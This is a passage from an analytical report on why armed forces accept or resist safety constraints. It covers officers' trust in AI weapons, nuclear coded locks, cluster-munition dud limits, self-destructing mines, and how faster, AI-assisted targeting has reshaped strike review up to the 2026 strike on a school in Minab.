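Cadets were less cautious than the senior officers. In November 2023, nearly 500 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American university students to become officers, took the same kind of survey. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) found that they trusted AI more and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This is the clearest sign in any of these surveys that people with military careers ahead of them would accept more mistakes in return for performance. This willingness may fade with experience, or it may last as they become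 commanders.

In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) called it a serious problem that officers can endorse systems they don't trust. An officer who favors human control in a survey might therefore still approve a weapon without it.

### Hegseth, Bradley and a former Ranger

In May 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, sounded more cautious about AI in public than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Bradley told a special forces conference in Tampa that troops must be "very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). In January, the month of his memorandum on speeding up the military's adoption of AI, Hegseth had told SpaceX employees that he would reject models "that won't allow you to fight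 wars". He wanted systems free of "ideological constraints" on lawful military uses.

Bradley's and Hegseth's positions conflict less than their tone suggests. Bradley said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, as long as people were confident that it would direct violence only where they intended. He did not ask for a person to approve every strike. In April he had told senators that sustained investment in AI and autonomous systems was critical (*SOF at the Edge*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). Hegseth objected to limits built into a supplier's product. An officer could consistently want a reliable weapon, as Bradley does, and want to use it lawfully without a supplier's veto, as Hegseth does.

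Hegseth's remark expresses an extreme perceived penalty, since a model that prevents its owner from fighting is useless in war. But he didn't measure how much any limit reduces performance, and his word "ideological" is a complaint about motives. Some support for human control remains within the administration. President Trump told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026).

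Other officials emphasised different uses of AI. An anonymous Pentagon official told AP that the aim was to help troops find targets and strike them faster. Melissa Johnson, who runs acquisition for Special Operations Command, said AI should enhance operators' judgment and reduce their routine work. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's CSET told AP that the military is often more cautious than the public thinks, because commanders also want to avoid friendly fire, civilian deaths and misidentified targets. Horowitz similarly told NOTUS in June that he trusted the military to put reliability first. On this view, many constraints improve performance, and commanders may want them for purely military reasons.

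Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, makes that case from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute. During a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, radio intercepts showed that the enemy was closing in, and Ramos's snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

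He thinks that software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome. But he would not let it make the decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. His story shows why a combat veteran might see human judgment as part of what makes a force effective, and so perceive little or no penalty in requiring it. It doesn't show that people judge better than machines, because the soldiers in it were experienced and well equipped and still misread the evidence.

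### An experiment that states the cost

Students, voters and war-college officers don't buy weapons, and their survey ratings have no consequences for them. A more serious problem for the hypothesis is that none of these studies told people that a particular constraint would lose a particular share of targets and then asked whether they would keep it. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment planned for May 2026 with about 1,500 American adults, has the same gap. According to its registration, it will vary the type of decision and how it is governed, but not how much the safeguard reduces performance.

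A better experiment would ask officers and procurement officials to choose between two versions of the same drone, one of which requires human approval before each strike. Everyone would read the same estimate of how many wrongful strikes approval prevents. The researcher would then tell three randomly assigned groups that requiring approval means losing 0, 10 or 20 percent of lawful targets, respectively. A fourth group would get no figure, as in most real purchases, and would write down their own estimate after choosing.

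Suppose the shares choosing the constrained drone in the first three groups were 80, 60 and 40 percent, and 45 percent in the group without a figure. If we draw straight lines between the first three points, people without a figure would be choosing as if requiring approval lost 17.5 percent of targets. If a field trial then found a loss of only 2 percent, we would expect 76 percent to choose the constrained drone once they believed the trial. Mistaken beliefs would then account for 31 percentage points of refusal. If instead only 45 percent chose it when told that it lost no targets, most of the refusal would have some other cause. Some people may also avoid the constrained drone because they do not know how many targets it would lose, which is why their written estimates matter.

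The researcher could also test for objections to outside authority by varying whether the approval rule comes from the participants' own service or from a supplier.

Such an experiment would need about 385 people in each group, or roughly 1,540 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 50 to 40 percent. That is more than 15 times the number of officers in Lushenko's study, although the experiment would need fewer people if each made several choices. Officials who are already writing the requirements for a real drone would make the best participants, because the researcher could later check whether the contract included human approval.

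## Have armed forces refused safety devices for nuclear weapons, mines and cluster munitions?

American forces have readily accepted some safety devices for their weapons and resisted others. Since the 1960s, presidents and defense secretaries have asked them to accept coded locks on nuclear weapons, bomblets that almost never fail to explode, and landmines that destroy themselves within weeks. In one disputed case, the forces may have installed a lock and then left it open.

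### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It interrupts a circuit that the weapon needs to arm, so a crew without the code can't set off a nuclear explosion. A higher headquarters holds the code and releases it with the order to fire. Later versions shut down after a few wrong guesses, and engineers put them deep enough in the weapon that a thief would have to take it apart to bypass them.

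By 1960 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some mounted on allied aircraft and missiles with only a few American guards nearby. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that officials wanted locks to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they considered readiness more important. A lock could reduce readiness because entering a code takes time, and because the code might never arrive if a Soviet strike had destroyed the headquarters that held it.

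The second problem was more serious. President Eisenhower had authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, and a lock could make that authority useless. The locks' supporters wanted to remove this ability to fire without word from Washington, but some commanders wanted to keep it. A crew that had to wait for the president's order anyway would lose little if the code came in the same message.

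President Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit locks. Wiesner (1962), in *Permissive Action Links*, then gave Kennedy a set of options with estimated costs and completion dates. A week later, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon already in NATO commands or on its way there, whether American or allied forces held it. He also sought extra money for the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the warheads. Engineers had first called the device a "prescribed action link", but officials changed "prescribed" to "permissive" because it sounded less restrictive and might placate the military.

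Kennedy's order did not cover missiles based in the United States or on submarines. In August 1963, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, the main land-based missile, until they had studied a feasibility report. The Air Force eventually installed coded locks on Minuteman, but whether they constrained anyone is disputed. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set every code to eight zeros and kept it that way until 1977. He recalled a checklist instruction for crews to make sure the dials still read zero. In 2014 the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

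No public document settles the dispute. If Blair was right, a count of installed locks would show full adoption of the constraint, even though the command had disabled it for fear of delay.

The US Navy kept coded locks off its submarine missiles until the 1990s. These missiles are supposed to survive an attack that destroys everything else, but messages reach a submerged submarine slowly and unreliably. A lock that depended on a message from shore could have disabled the missiles after such an attack. The Navy relied instead on rules that required several people on board to act together, and no foreign army had access to the missiles.

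A Pentagon review in 1994 called for coded controls on submarines too, and the Navy had them by 1997. Outside experts usually describe a system in which the launch order contains the combination to a safe on board, which holds a key the captain needs to fire. This design requires no change to the missile and relies on a message the crew must wait for anyway. The Soviet Union had also collapsed by then, so it is hard to tell whether the Navy accepted the controls because the lock had become less of a burden or because a surprise attack had become less likely.

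Some resistance had nothing to do with speed. Britain's Royal Navy also refused locks on its nuclear missiles. The BBC reported in 2007 that one argument against them in the 1960s was that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might disobey orders.

Nobody has used a permissive action link (PAL) in a nuclear war, and no public trial compares launch times with and without one. The United States kept these locks and extended them to more weapons, which suggests that the performance penalty was tolerable but doesn't show how large it was.

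### The 1 percent rule for cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. Bomblets that fail to explode, known as duds, can kill people who pick them up or step on them years later. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported at least 1,063 cluster munition casualties in 2025.

A single salvo can leave many duds. The American M26 rocket carries 644 bomblets, according to Army Times (2025), and one tracked launcher fires twelve rockets, for a total of 7,728 bomblets. Human Rights Watch (2006) cites two Pentagon reports for the 5 and 16 percent failure rates in the table, and gives 23 percent as the highest rate for some of the rockets.

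| Share of bomblets that fail | Duds from one twelve-rocket salvo |
|---|---|
| 1% | 77 |
| 5% | 386 |
| 16% | 1,236 |
| 23% | 1,777 |

A bomblet that fails to explode also does no damage to the enemy. Cutting the failure rate from 16 to 1 percent would produce about 18 percent more explosions from the same salvo. A weapon that meets a strict dud limit should therefore work better than one that doesn't, provided the improved fuzes don't cost too much or take up too much space. The performance penalty comes from giving up the old weapons before enough new ones are ready.

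Duds also endanger the army that fires them. *Operation Desert Storm*, a 1993 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, reports that American submunitions killed at least 25 US personnel in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army required a dud rate of 5 percent or less for artillery bomblets but had only a goal for rockets, and it kept no data on how many bomblets failed in the war.

Defense Secretary William Cohen responded in 2001 with a policy that new submunitions entering full production from fiscal year 2005 should work at least 99 percent of the time. The Army's new guided rocket missed that standard in tests, with a dud rate of 1.2 to 7.6 percent depending on range. In November 2003 a council of senior officers accepted the Army's request for a looser limit, which Department of Defense records give as 2 percent at most ranges and 4 percent at the shortest and longest.

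The Army later stopped buying the bomblet version of this rocket. StrategyPage's *No More Unguided MLRS Rockets* (2006) attributed the change mainly to the failure to get the dud rate below 1 percent, while the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) dates the Army's decision to December 2008 and cites a dud rate of up to 5 percent. The Army turned to a warhead that sprays metal fragments instead of scattering bomblets. Here the constraint did change what the Army bought, though it took years.

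In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates extended the standard to weapons already in storage. After 2018, American forces would be allowed to use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded, and no commander could waive the rule. Until then, a combatant commander, a senior officer who runs US operations in a region or field, had to approve any use of the older types. According to a diplomatic cable published in Scoop's *Q&A On New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy*, each service would have to check its dud rate after use in the field, which the Army had failed to do in 1991.

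The rule threatened a stock that the Pentagon had counted in 2004 at 5.5 million cluster munitions, with about 728.5 million submunitions, according to Human Rights Watch. A State Department official said in 2008 that in some cases cluster munitions made up as much as half of tactical indirect fire support, mainly artillery and rockets. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, the only American type that officials said met the standard by 2016 was the CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon for attacking vehicles, and its maker announced that year that it would stop production.

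On November 30, 2017, thirteen months before the ban on older cluster munitions was due to take effect, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced it with a policy that let commanders keep using them in extreme situations. The services could keep the old weapons until they had enough replacements, with no deadline. A Pentagon spokesman said that removing them would create "a critical capability gap" (Doubleday, 2017, *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*). Shanahan cited stronger adversaries and years of underfunding for replacements. He and the admiral in charge of US forces in the Pacific also argued that a war with North Korea might require the old stock.

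The gap was probably real, though the Pentagon had helped create it during the nine years it had to prepare. Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, called it "self-imposed" and saw the new policy as a way to gain time. The war in Ukraine later showed that the old weapons still had military value. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster shells in July 2023 because ordinary shells were running short, and that October Ukraine reportedly used American cluster missiles to destroy nine Russian helicopters at two airfields.

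Congress has applied a separate 1 percent limit to exports in its annual spending laws. President Biden waived it at least seven times for those transfers to Ukraine, according to Basmaci and Chappell in *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*.

Shanahan kept a version of the standard for new purchases. The Pentagon may buy only cluster munitions that meet the 1 percent limit or have "advanced features" to reduce the danger from duds. The second option is vague enough to allow a weapon that exceeds the limit.

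The Pentagon made its first large purchase under this policy on September 30, 2025, when it signed a contract with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for a shell called the XM1208. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) values the deal at $210 million over three years, and Basmaci and Chappell give the contract's ceiling as $829.1 million. The Army has since looked for American factories that could make 30,000 of the shells a year.

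The XM1208 has several fuzes meant to keep its dud rate below 1 percent, and the Army told The Intercept that tests had shown it complied with policy. Field results could be much worse. The maker of an earlier Israeli bomblet, the M85, advertised a hazardous dud rate below 0.1 percent, but researchers who examined strikes from the 2006 Lebanon war found that about 10 percent had failed. Soft ground, trees and ageing fuzes cause failures that a test range may not reproduce. In 2026 two members of Congress, Jacobs and Houlahan, asked the Pentagon for the XM1208's dud rate and the conditions under which it was tested.

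The new XM1208 shell also holds only nine bomblets, while the older M864 holds 72, and this reduction may matter more than the fuzes. At the 2 to 14 percent failure rates that Army Times gives for older American types, an M864 leaves between one and ten duds. An XM1208 would leave 0.9 on average even if 10 percent of its bomblets failed. At that rate, firing a year's output of 30,000 shells would still leave 27,000 duds, compared with 2,700 at a 1 percent failure rate.

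### Landmines that destroy themselves

A traditional landmine can stay dangerous for decades. A *self-destructing* mine blows itself up after a set time. If that fails, a mine that is also *self-deactivating* becomes inert when the battery it needs to fire runs down.

The main international standard is an amended protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, at least 90 percent must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. American policy is stricter in one respect, because it also applies both requirements to mines that soldiers lay by hand.

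American officials say their mines do far better than the protocol requires. In 2020 they put the chance that an anti-personnel mine would still be active after the set period at six in a million (The Washington Times, 2020). The Army's Volcano dispenser can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres (Sampson, 2026, *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*). A field of 960 mines would contain about one live mine after 120 days at the protocol's limit, compared with about one in every 170 such fields at the officials' rate.

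Such a low rate would still not make the land safe to use, because a mine with a dead battery still contains its explosive. When the United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine in November 2024, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told AFP that self-deactivation was "not enough" and that deminers must treat any explosive object as though it could go off (The Moscow Times (2024)).

The obvious military drawback is that the minefield expires. An army that wanted to block a valley for a year with 30-day mines would have to lay them about twelve times. But a short life also helps an army that expects to move, because a commander who knows when a field will clear itself can plan a counterattack through it. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) noted that concerns had arisen in the Gulf War about unintended casualties and the effect of mines on US forces' freedom to manoeuvre.

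As Just Security explains, the Bush administration decided in 2004 to give up persistent mines, meaning those without both self-destruct and self-deactivation features, and since January 2011 American forces have been allowed to use only anti-personnel mines that have both. Administrations have since repeatedly changed where the military may use these mines, and the Stimson Center traces most of the reversals.

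| Policy in force | Where US forces could use anti-personnel mines | Self-destruct and back-up required |
|---|---|---|
| Bush policy, from 2011 | Anywhere | Yes |
| Obama, 2014 | Korean Peninsula only | Yes |
| Trump, January 2020 | Anywhere | Yes |
| Biden, 2022 | Korean Peninsula only | Yes |
| Trump, December 2025 | Anywhere | Yes |

The two Trump policies use much of the same language. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020), Defense Secretary Mark Esper called mines a "force multiplier" and left their use to combatant commanders, but required every activated mine to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a back-up. Hegseth repeated all of this in a memo issued by the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. However, Esper told the services to keep dismantling the persistent mines left in old stockpiles, while Hegseth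 told them to dismantle only mines that are unsafe or don't work. The military is still barred from using persistent mines in war, but some might be available if a later secretary lifted that ban.

Hegseth also ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one, and his memo remains in force until he signs a replacement.

American forces may already have scattered mines again, though these were anti-tank mines, which the Korean limit never covered. In March 2026 weapons experts identified American BLU-91/B mines in images from Iran, and US Central Command declined to comment (CBS News). Some lay near a missile base outside Shiraz, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026). The last known American use of this air-dropped system was in 1991, and crews can set its mines to destroy themselves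 after as little as four hours (The War Zone). A short timer would suit an attempt to trap missile launchers briefly, so the self-destruct feature may not have made the mines less useful for this mission.

### Why some constraints lasted

Outside authority explains the locks in Europe best. Kennedy could withhold the weapons, so a commander who wanted them had to accept the locks. Gates had no similar power over his successors. Commanders could not waive his rule, but a later deputy secretary could cancel it with a memo. Congress's limit on exports has formally lasted longer, but presidents set it aside whenever they decided that Ukraine's need was greater.

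Danger to their own side helped persuade armed forces to accept safety devices in two of the cases. A stolen or misused nuclear weapon threatened the United States itself, and an old minefield can block the army that laid it. Automatic ground collision avoidance, which takes over a fighter jet that is about to crash, appeals to pilots for the same reason. But submunitions had killed American soldiers too, and the United States still dropped the 2018 deadline.

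The difference between mines and cluster munitions seems to be mostly one of engineering and timing. The military had self-destructing mines in stock before it gave up the persistent ones, while Gates set a date for giving up old cluster munitions in the hope that industry would produce replacements by then. When industry didn't, the Pentagon dropped the deadline but kept a softened 1 percent standard for new purchases, which doesn't require giving up any existing weapons. This supports the idea that penalties shape adoption. It is weaker evidence for the role of mistaken beliefs, because giving up the old cluster munitions would have been a real loss. The nuclear locks are closer to a case of untested fear, but nobody has measured their performance penalty.

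The limits on where American forces may use mines have changed with the party in the White House while the mines stayed the same, which points to politics rather than performance as the explanation. In Europe, the threat from Russia mattered more. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, with Poland's exit taking effect in February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty also bans self-destructing anti-personnel mines, so better engineering could not have reduced the military disadvantage to its members.

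## How has the demand for speed changed the review of targets?

Target review consists of the checks that intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders make before anyone approves a strike. It needs no hardware, unlike a coded lock or a better fuze, so a leader can tighten or loosen it with a single order. American leaders have done both repeatedly since the 1960s.

### Targets chosen in capitals

From 1965 to 1968, President Johnson and a few advisers picked many of the targets for the bombing of North Vietnam themselves, often over lunch on Tuesdays. No military officer regularly attended these lunches until late 1967. Johnson feared that a careless attack would bring China or the Soviet Union into the war. In the spring of 1965, Washington kept pilots from attacking Soviet-supplied missile sites that were still under construction. That July, one of these missiles shot down an American jet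 for the first time.

Many officers concluded that civilian interference had lost the Vietnam War. The historian Mark Clodfelter disagrees. He argues that heavier bombing of the North would probably not have stopped communist forces in the South, because before 1968 they needed only about 34 tons of outside supplies a day, which fewer than twenty army trucks could carry. The restrictions on bombing could still have led to aircrew deaths.

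Faster target processing did not make the air war succeed either. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how US forces used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos and find supply convoys. The project was expensive and at best mildly successful, and the enemy easily fooled the sensors.

In NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, all nineteen members had to agree on the broad classes of target, and the larger allies also reviewed individual targets they considered sensitive. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, told senators that he would have attacked targets in Belgrade, "the head of the snake", on the first night. His complaint was partly about time but mostly about who made the decisions. NATO accepted the arrangement because the alliance might have split without it.

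All this review did not prevent the worst targeting mistake of the war. On May 7, 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to strike a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong. The databases that should have exposed the error still lacked the address the embassy had moved to in 1996. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target before the strike but failed to stop it.

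The clearest early case of targets lost to delay came two years later in Afghanistan. Thomas Ricks reported in The Washington Post in November 2001 that the Air Force believed it had had senior Taliban and al-Qaeda members in its sights as many as ten times in six weeks, but had not received clearance in time. A leader in a moving car may be out of reach within minutes, so slow approval can mean losing the target. However, nobody could check how many of these targets were the people the Air Force thought they were.

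### The steps of a review

Suppose American planners want to bomb a town workshop where an enemy assembles rockets. Analysts must first show that it is a valid target. Aftergood (2016) explains in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* that, under a 230-page Pentagon manual, a target must perform some function for the enemy, that function must bear on the commander's objectives, and an attack must comply with the law of war. A workshop that the enemy abandoned last year would fail the first requirement.

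Staff then compare the site with the no-strike list, a register of sites such as hospitals, schools, embassies and mosques that forces may not attack unless the sites lose their protection. The list protects a site only if someone has entered it correctly, and Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) set out separate procedures for nominating a site, verifying it, sharing the list and changing a site's status.

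The next step is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm a planned strike would cause. The modern method dates from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) and has five levels. At the lowest, an analyst checks whether any civilian building lies within the danger area of the weapons that might be used. If none does, the estimate is low and the analysis can stop. If one does, the analyst works through the higher levels, choosing a smaller bomb, a fuze that detonates the bomb underground or a different angle of attack. At the fifth level, the analyst uses the type of building and the time of day to forecast how many civilians would die. Because the detailed work is needed only near civilians, a strike on an isolated bunker can clear this step quickly.

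The analysts qualify in a five-day course with twelve hours of practical exercises, according to the August syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026).

A military lawyer then advises on whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. The commander, not the lawyer, approves the strike, and the damage estimate determines how senior that commander must be. The Joint Staff also lists a separate procedure for sensitive targets, which can go as high as the defense secretary or the president.

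For years, US forces set a cutoff for civilian deaths in each campaign, and any strike likely to exceed it had to go to a higher authority. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the cutoff was 30, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve strikes above it. The New York Times reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all of them went ahead. Rumsfeld's review therefore added a step but stopped none of the proposed strikes, though it may have kept commanders from proposing worse ones.

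The Pentagon dropped the cutoff in 2018, Defense Daily reports. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told the publication that without such a number, nothing forces a discussion of how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The Pentagon answered that its estimates are rigorous and regularly updated. That doesn't really address her objection, because a captain can't determine from a good forecast of ten deaths whether ten is too many.

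### How long the checks take

The public manuals describe the steps but don't appear to give standard times for them. Published times come from individual cases and cover different parts of the process.

| Case | Reported time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to kill Saddam Hussein, April 2003 | About 45 minutes | From the tip to the bombs |
| Drone strike in Kabul, August 2021 | About 8 hours | Watching one car before attacking it |
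| Gaza, late 2023 | About 20 seconds | One officer's check of a name on a list; Israel disputes this account |

The Baghdad strike killed civilians, but Saddam Hussein was not in the building. Human Rights Watch later found that all fifty acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders in that war had missed the leader they targeted. In Kabul, analysts followed an aid worker's white Toyota and mistook him for an Islamic State bomber. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force general who investigated blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Eight hours of surveillance did not correct the mistake, because everyone interpreted the pictures on the assumption that he was the bomber.

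Extra checks may add little protection when reviewers rely on the same information. If five reviewers work independently and each catches half of all mistaken targets, all five will miss only about 3 percent of them (0.5⁵). But if they all rely on the same faulty database entry, a mistake that the first reviewer misses will probably get past the others too, so five checks will take longer than one and catch about the same number of mistakes.

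The collateral damage estimate has this weakness because it takes the target's identity as given. If analysts believe a building is a barracks, they count the people inside as soldiers, and the expected number of civilian deaths can be zero.

### Afghanistan after July 2009

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of international forces in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive that restricted air strikes and artillery fire against houses. Two months earlier American bombs had killed dozens of civilians in the village of Granai. McChrystal told his troops that they could win firefights and still lose the war if they killed civilians. He allowed strikes on houses in self-defence when troops had no other option.

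Soldiers and their families complained that the rules were getting Americans killed. In the best-known case, at Ganjgal that September, insurgents ambushed American advisers and Afghan troops, and a nearby headquarters refused or delayed the artillery and air support the advisers requested. Five Americans died. An Army investigation blamed negligent leadership at the headquarters rather than the directive, which permitted fire in such an emergency.

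The overall numbers seemed to support the complaint. The table combines UN counts of civilians killed in air attacks with approximate American military deaths.

| Year | Civilians killed in air attacks | US troops killed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 552 | 155 |
| 2009 | 359 | About 315 |
| 2010 | 171 | About 500 |

American deaths tripled between 2008 and 2010, roughly in proportion to the number of American troops, which rose from about 30,000 at the start of 2009 to about 100,000 in the summer of 2010. Many of the added troops went to the most violent districts. The directive therefore probably explains little of the increase in deaths, though these totals can't rule out a small effect or show what happened to units that needed air support and didn't get it.

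The Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis led in 2010, used military records and interviews to examine whether reducing civilian harm had made troops less safe or less effective. It found no sign that it had. Lewis later estimated that about half of the civilian deaths US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In these cases, correct identification would have spared civilians without sparing the enemy. Much of this military study remains classified, so outsiders cannot redo the analysis.

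Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro (2010) compared Afghan districts with similar earlier trends in violence and found that a typical incident in which international forces killed civilians led to about six more insurgent attacks in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. They did not find the same lasting effect in Iraq. Jason Lyall, a political scientist, has found that air strikes in Afghanistan led to more insurgent attacks whether or not they killed civilians. If he is right, the directive could have helped by reducing the number of strikes, even where review did not make them more accurate.

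Either result changes how we should calculate the performance penalty. A restriction that lets one insurgent escape today may prevent several attacks over the following weeks, which a count of lost targets would not include. But the soldier under fire faces the added risk immediately, while the benefit goes to whoever patrols the district next month. This helps explain why a rule seemed burdensome to the people who had to follow it even when its overall penalty looked small.

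When General David Petraeus took over in 2010, he kept the directive's main restrictions but told subordinate commanders not to add their own without his approval. Some troops had evidently been complaining about limits that McChrystal never set. The penalty they perceived was real, but part of it came from cautious officers lower in the chain of command.

### Who could approve a strike on Islamic State

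When the United States began bombing Islamic State in 2014, most strikes needed approval from a general in a strike cell, a headquarters room where staff watched the video feeds and ran the checks. In December 2016, during the battle for Mosul, the American commander let officers closer to the fighting approve more strikes because the existing review was too slow. Iraqi soldiers were taking heavy losses in the city, and a late air strike was of little use to a unit pinned down in a street.

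The following March an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on two snipers on a roof in western Mosul. The building collapsed and killed at least 105 civilians. American investigators blamed the collapse on explosives that Islamic State had placed there. The officers who approved the strike did not know about the explosives or the families sheltering below. A longer review would have helped only if it had produced that information.

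Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 air strikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted*, which The New York Times Magazine published in 2017. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, while the coalition put the figure at about one in 157. The delegation of authority can't explain the whole gap, because their sample included strikes from before it and the fighting had moved into crowded cities.

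A less noticed change, the wider use of self-defence to justify strikes, may have mattered more. Strikes in self-defence can skip much of the usual review, which makes sense when friendly troops are under fire. According to a 2021 New York Times investigation, one secretive American strike cell in Syria eventually used that justification for about 80 percent of its strikes, including some far from any front line. Lawfare describes forces as routinely circumventing the targeting process, and proposes auditing strikes afterward to discourage this, which would not delay the strikes.

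### The civilian harm plan and its cuts

In 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It created a centre of expertise and put specialists in the commands to map where civilians live and to challenge mistaken assumptions about a target. Most of these measures add information before a strike rather than another approval step.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* traces the plan to a 2018 mandate from Congress and to work under three of President Trump's first-term defense secretaries, James Mattis, Mark Esper and Christopher Miller, so it did not begin as a Democratic project. Austin wrote that the professionalism needed to protect civilians is also what makes the US military so effective, which suggests he saw no performance penalty in protecting them.

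Pete Hegseth took the opposite view. Soon after he became defense secretary in 2025, he drastically cut the Pentagon office Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to The Public's Radio's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. He had also fired the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force that February, and said he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks. After the war with Iran began, he complained of "stupid rules of engagement" that interfere with winning.

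As with his complaints about AI models, Hegseth published no estimate of the performance penalty, and most of the people he removed were not in a position to delay a pilot's strike. The timing suggests a political motive, because the weapons and procedures did not change between January and March 2025. But Hegseth's predecessors in Trump's first term had supported similar work, so his own convictions probably explain the removals better than his party does.

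### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark men as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the software had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war and was wrong in about one case in ten. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The 20-second figure is now a standard example of hollow human approval, and *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) repeats it.

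The Israeli military denied the core of this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. No outside body has seen the records that would settle the dispute. The 20 seconds may also cover only one stage of the process, since planning an attack on a house takes further work.

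If Abraham's sources are right, the checks were short because there were so many names, not because targets might escape. The sources said that the military often attacked men at home at night, where it expected to find them. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, while 20 minutes each would take about 12,300 hours. Fifty officers working eight hours a day could do the longer checks in about a month. That is a real burden for an intelligence service at war, but a modest one in a campaign that lasted two years.

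Israel also raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, which is a separate matter from how long a review takes. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on October 7, 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said they remained lawful. Officers who took longer to review targets under the same order would still have approved many of the same strikes.

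### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026 and hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That averages one every 86 seconds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, has said AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026), says the capacity of the Maven targeting software rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included large language models. She thinks this is eroding the ability to cross-check targets.

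On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Wondrasek gives an estimate of 120 children killed, while Common Dreams reports that at least 175 people died, most of them children.

The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that military investigators had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible and that an American Tomahawk had struck the school. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed the American role to The Washington Post. The Post's story, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), attributes the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

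The school had once been part of a military base. Just Security describes how, sometime between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. A sports field and blue and pink walls made the school easy to recognise, and satellite images showed its civilian use. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, reportedly used that entry to produce coordinates without comparing it with recent images.

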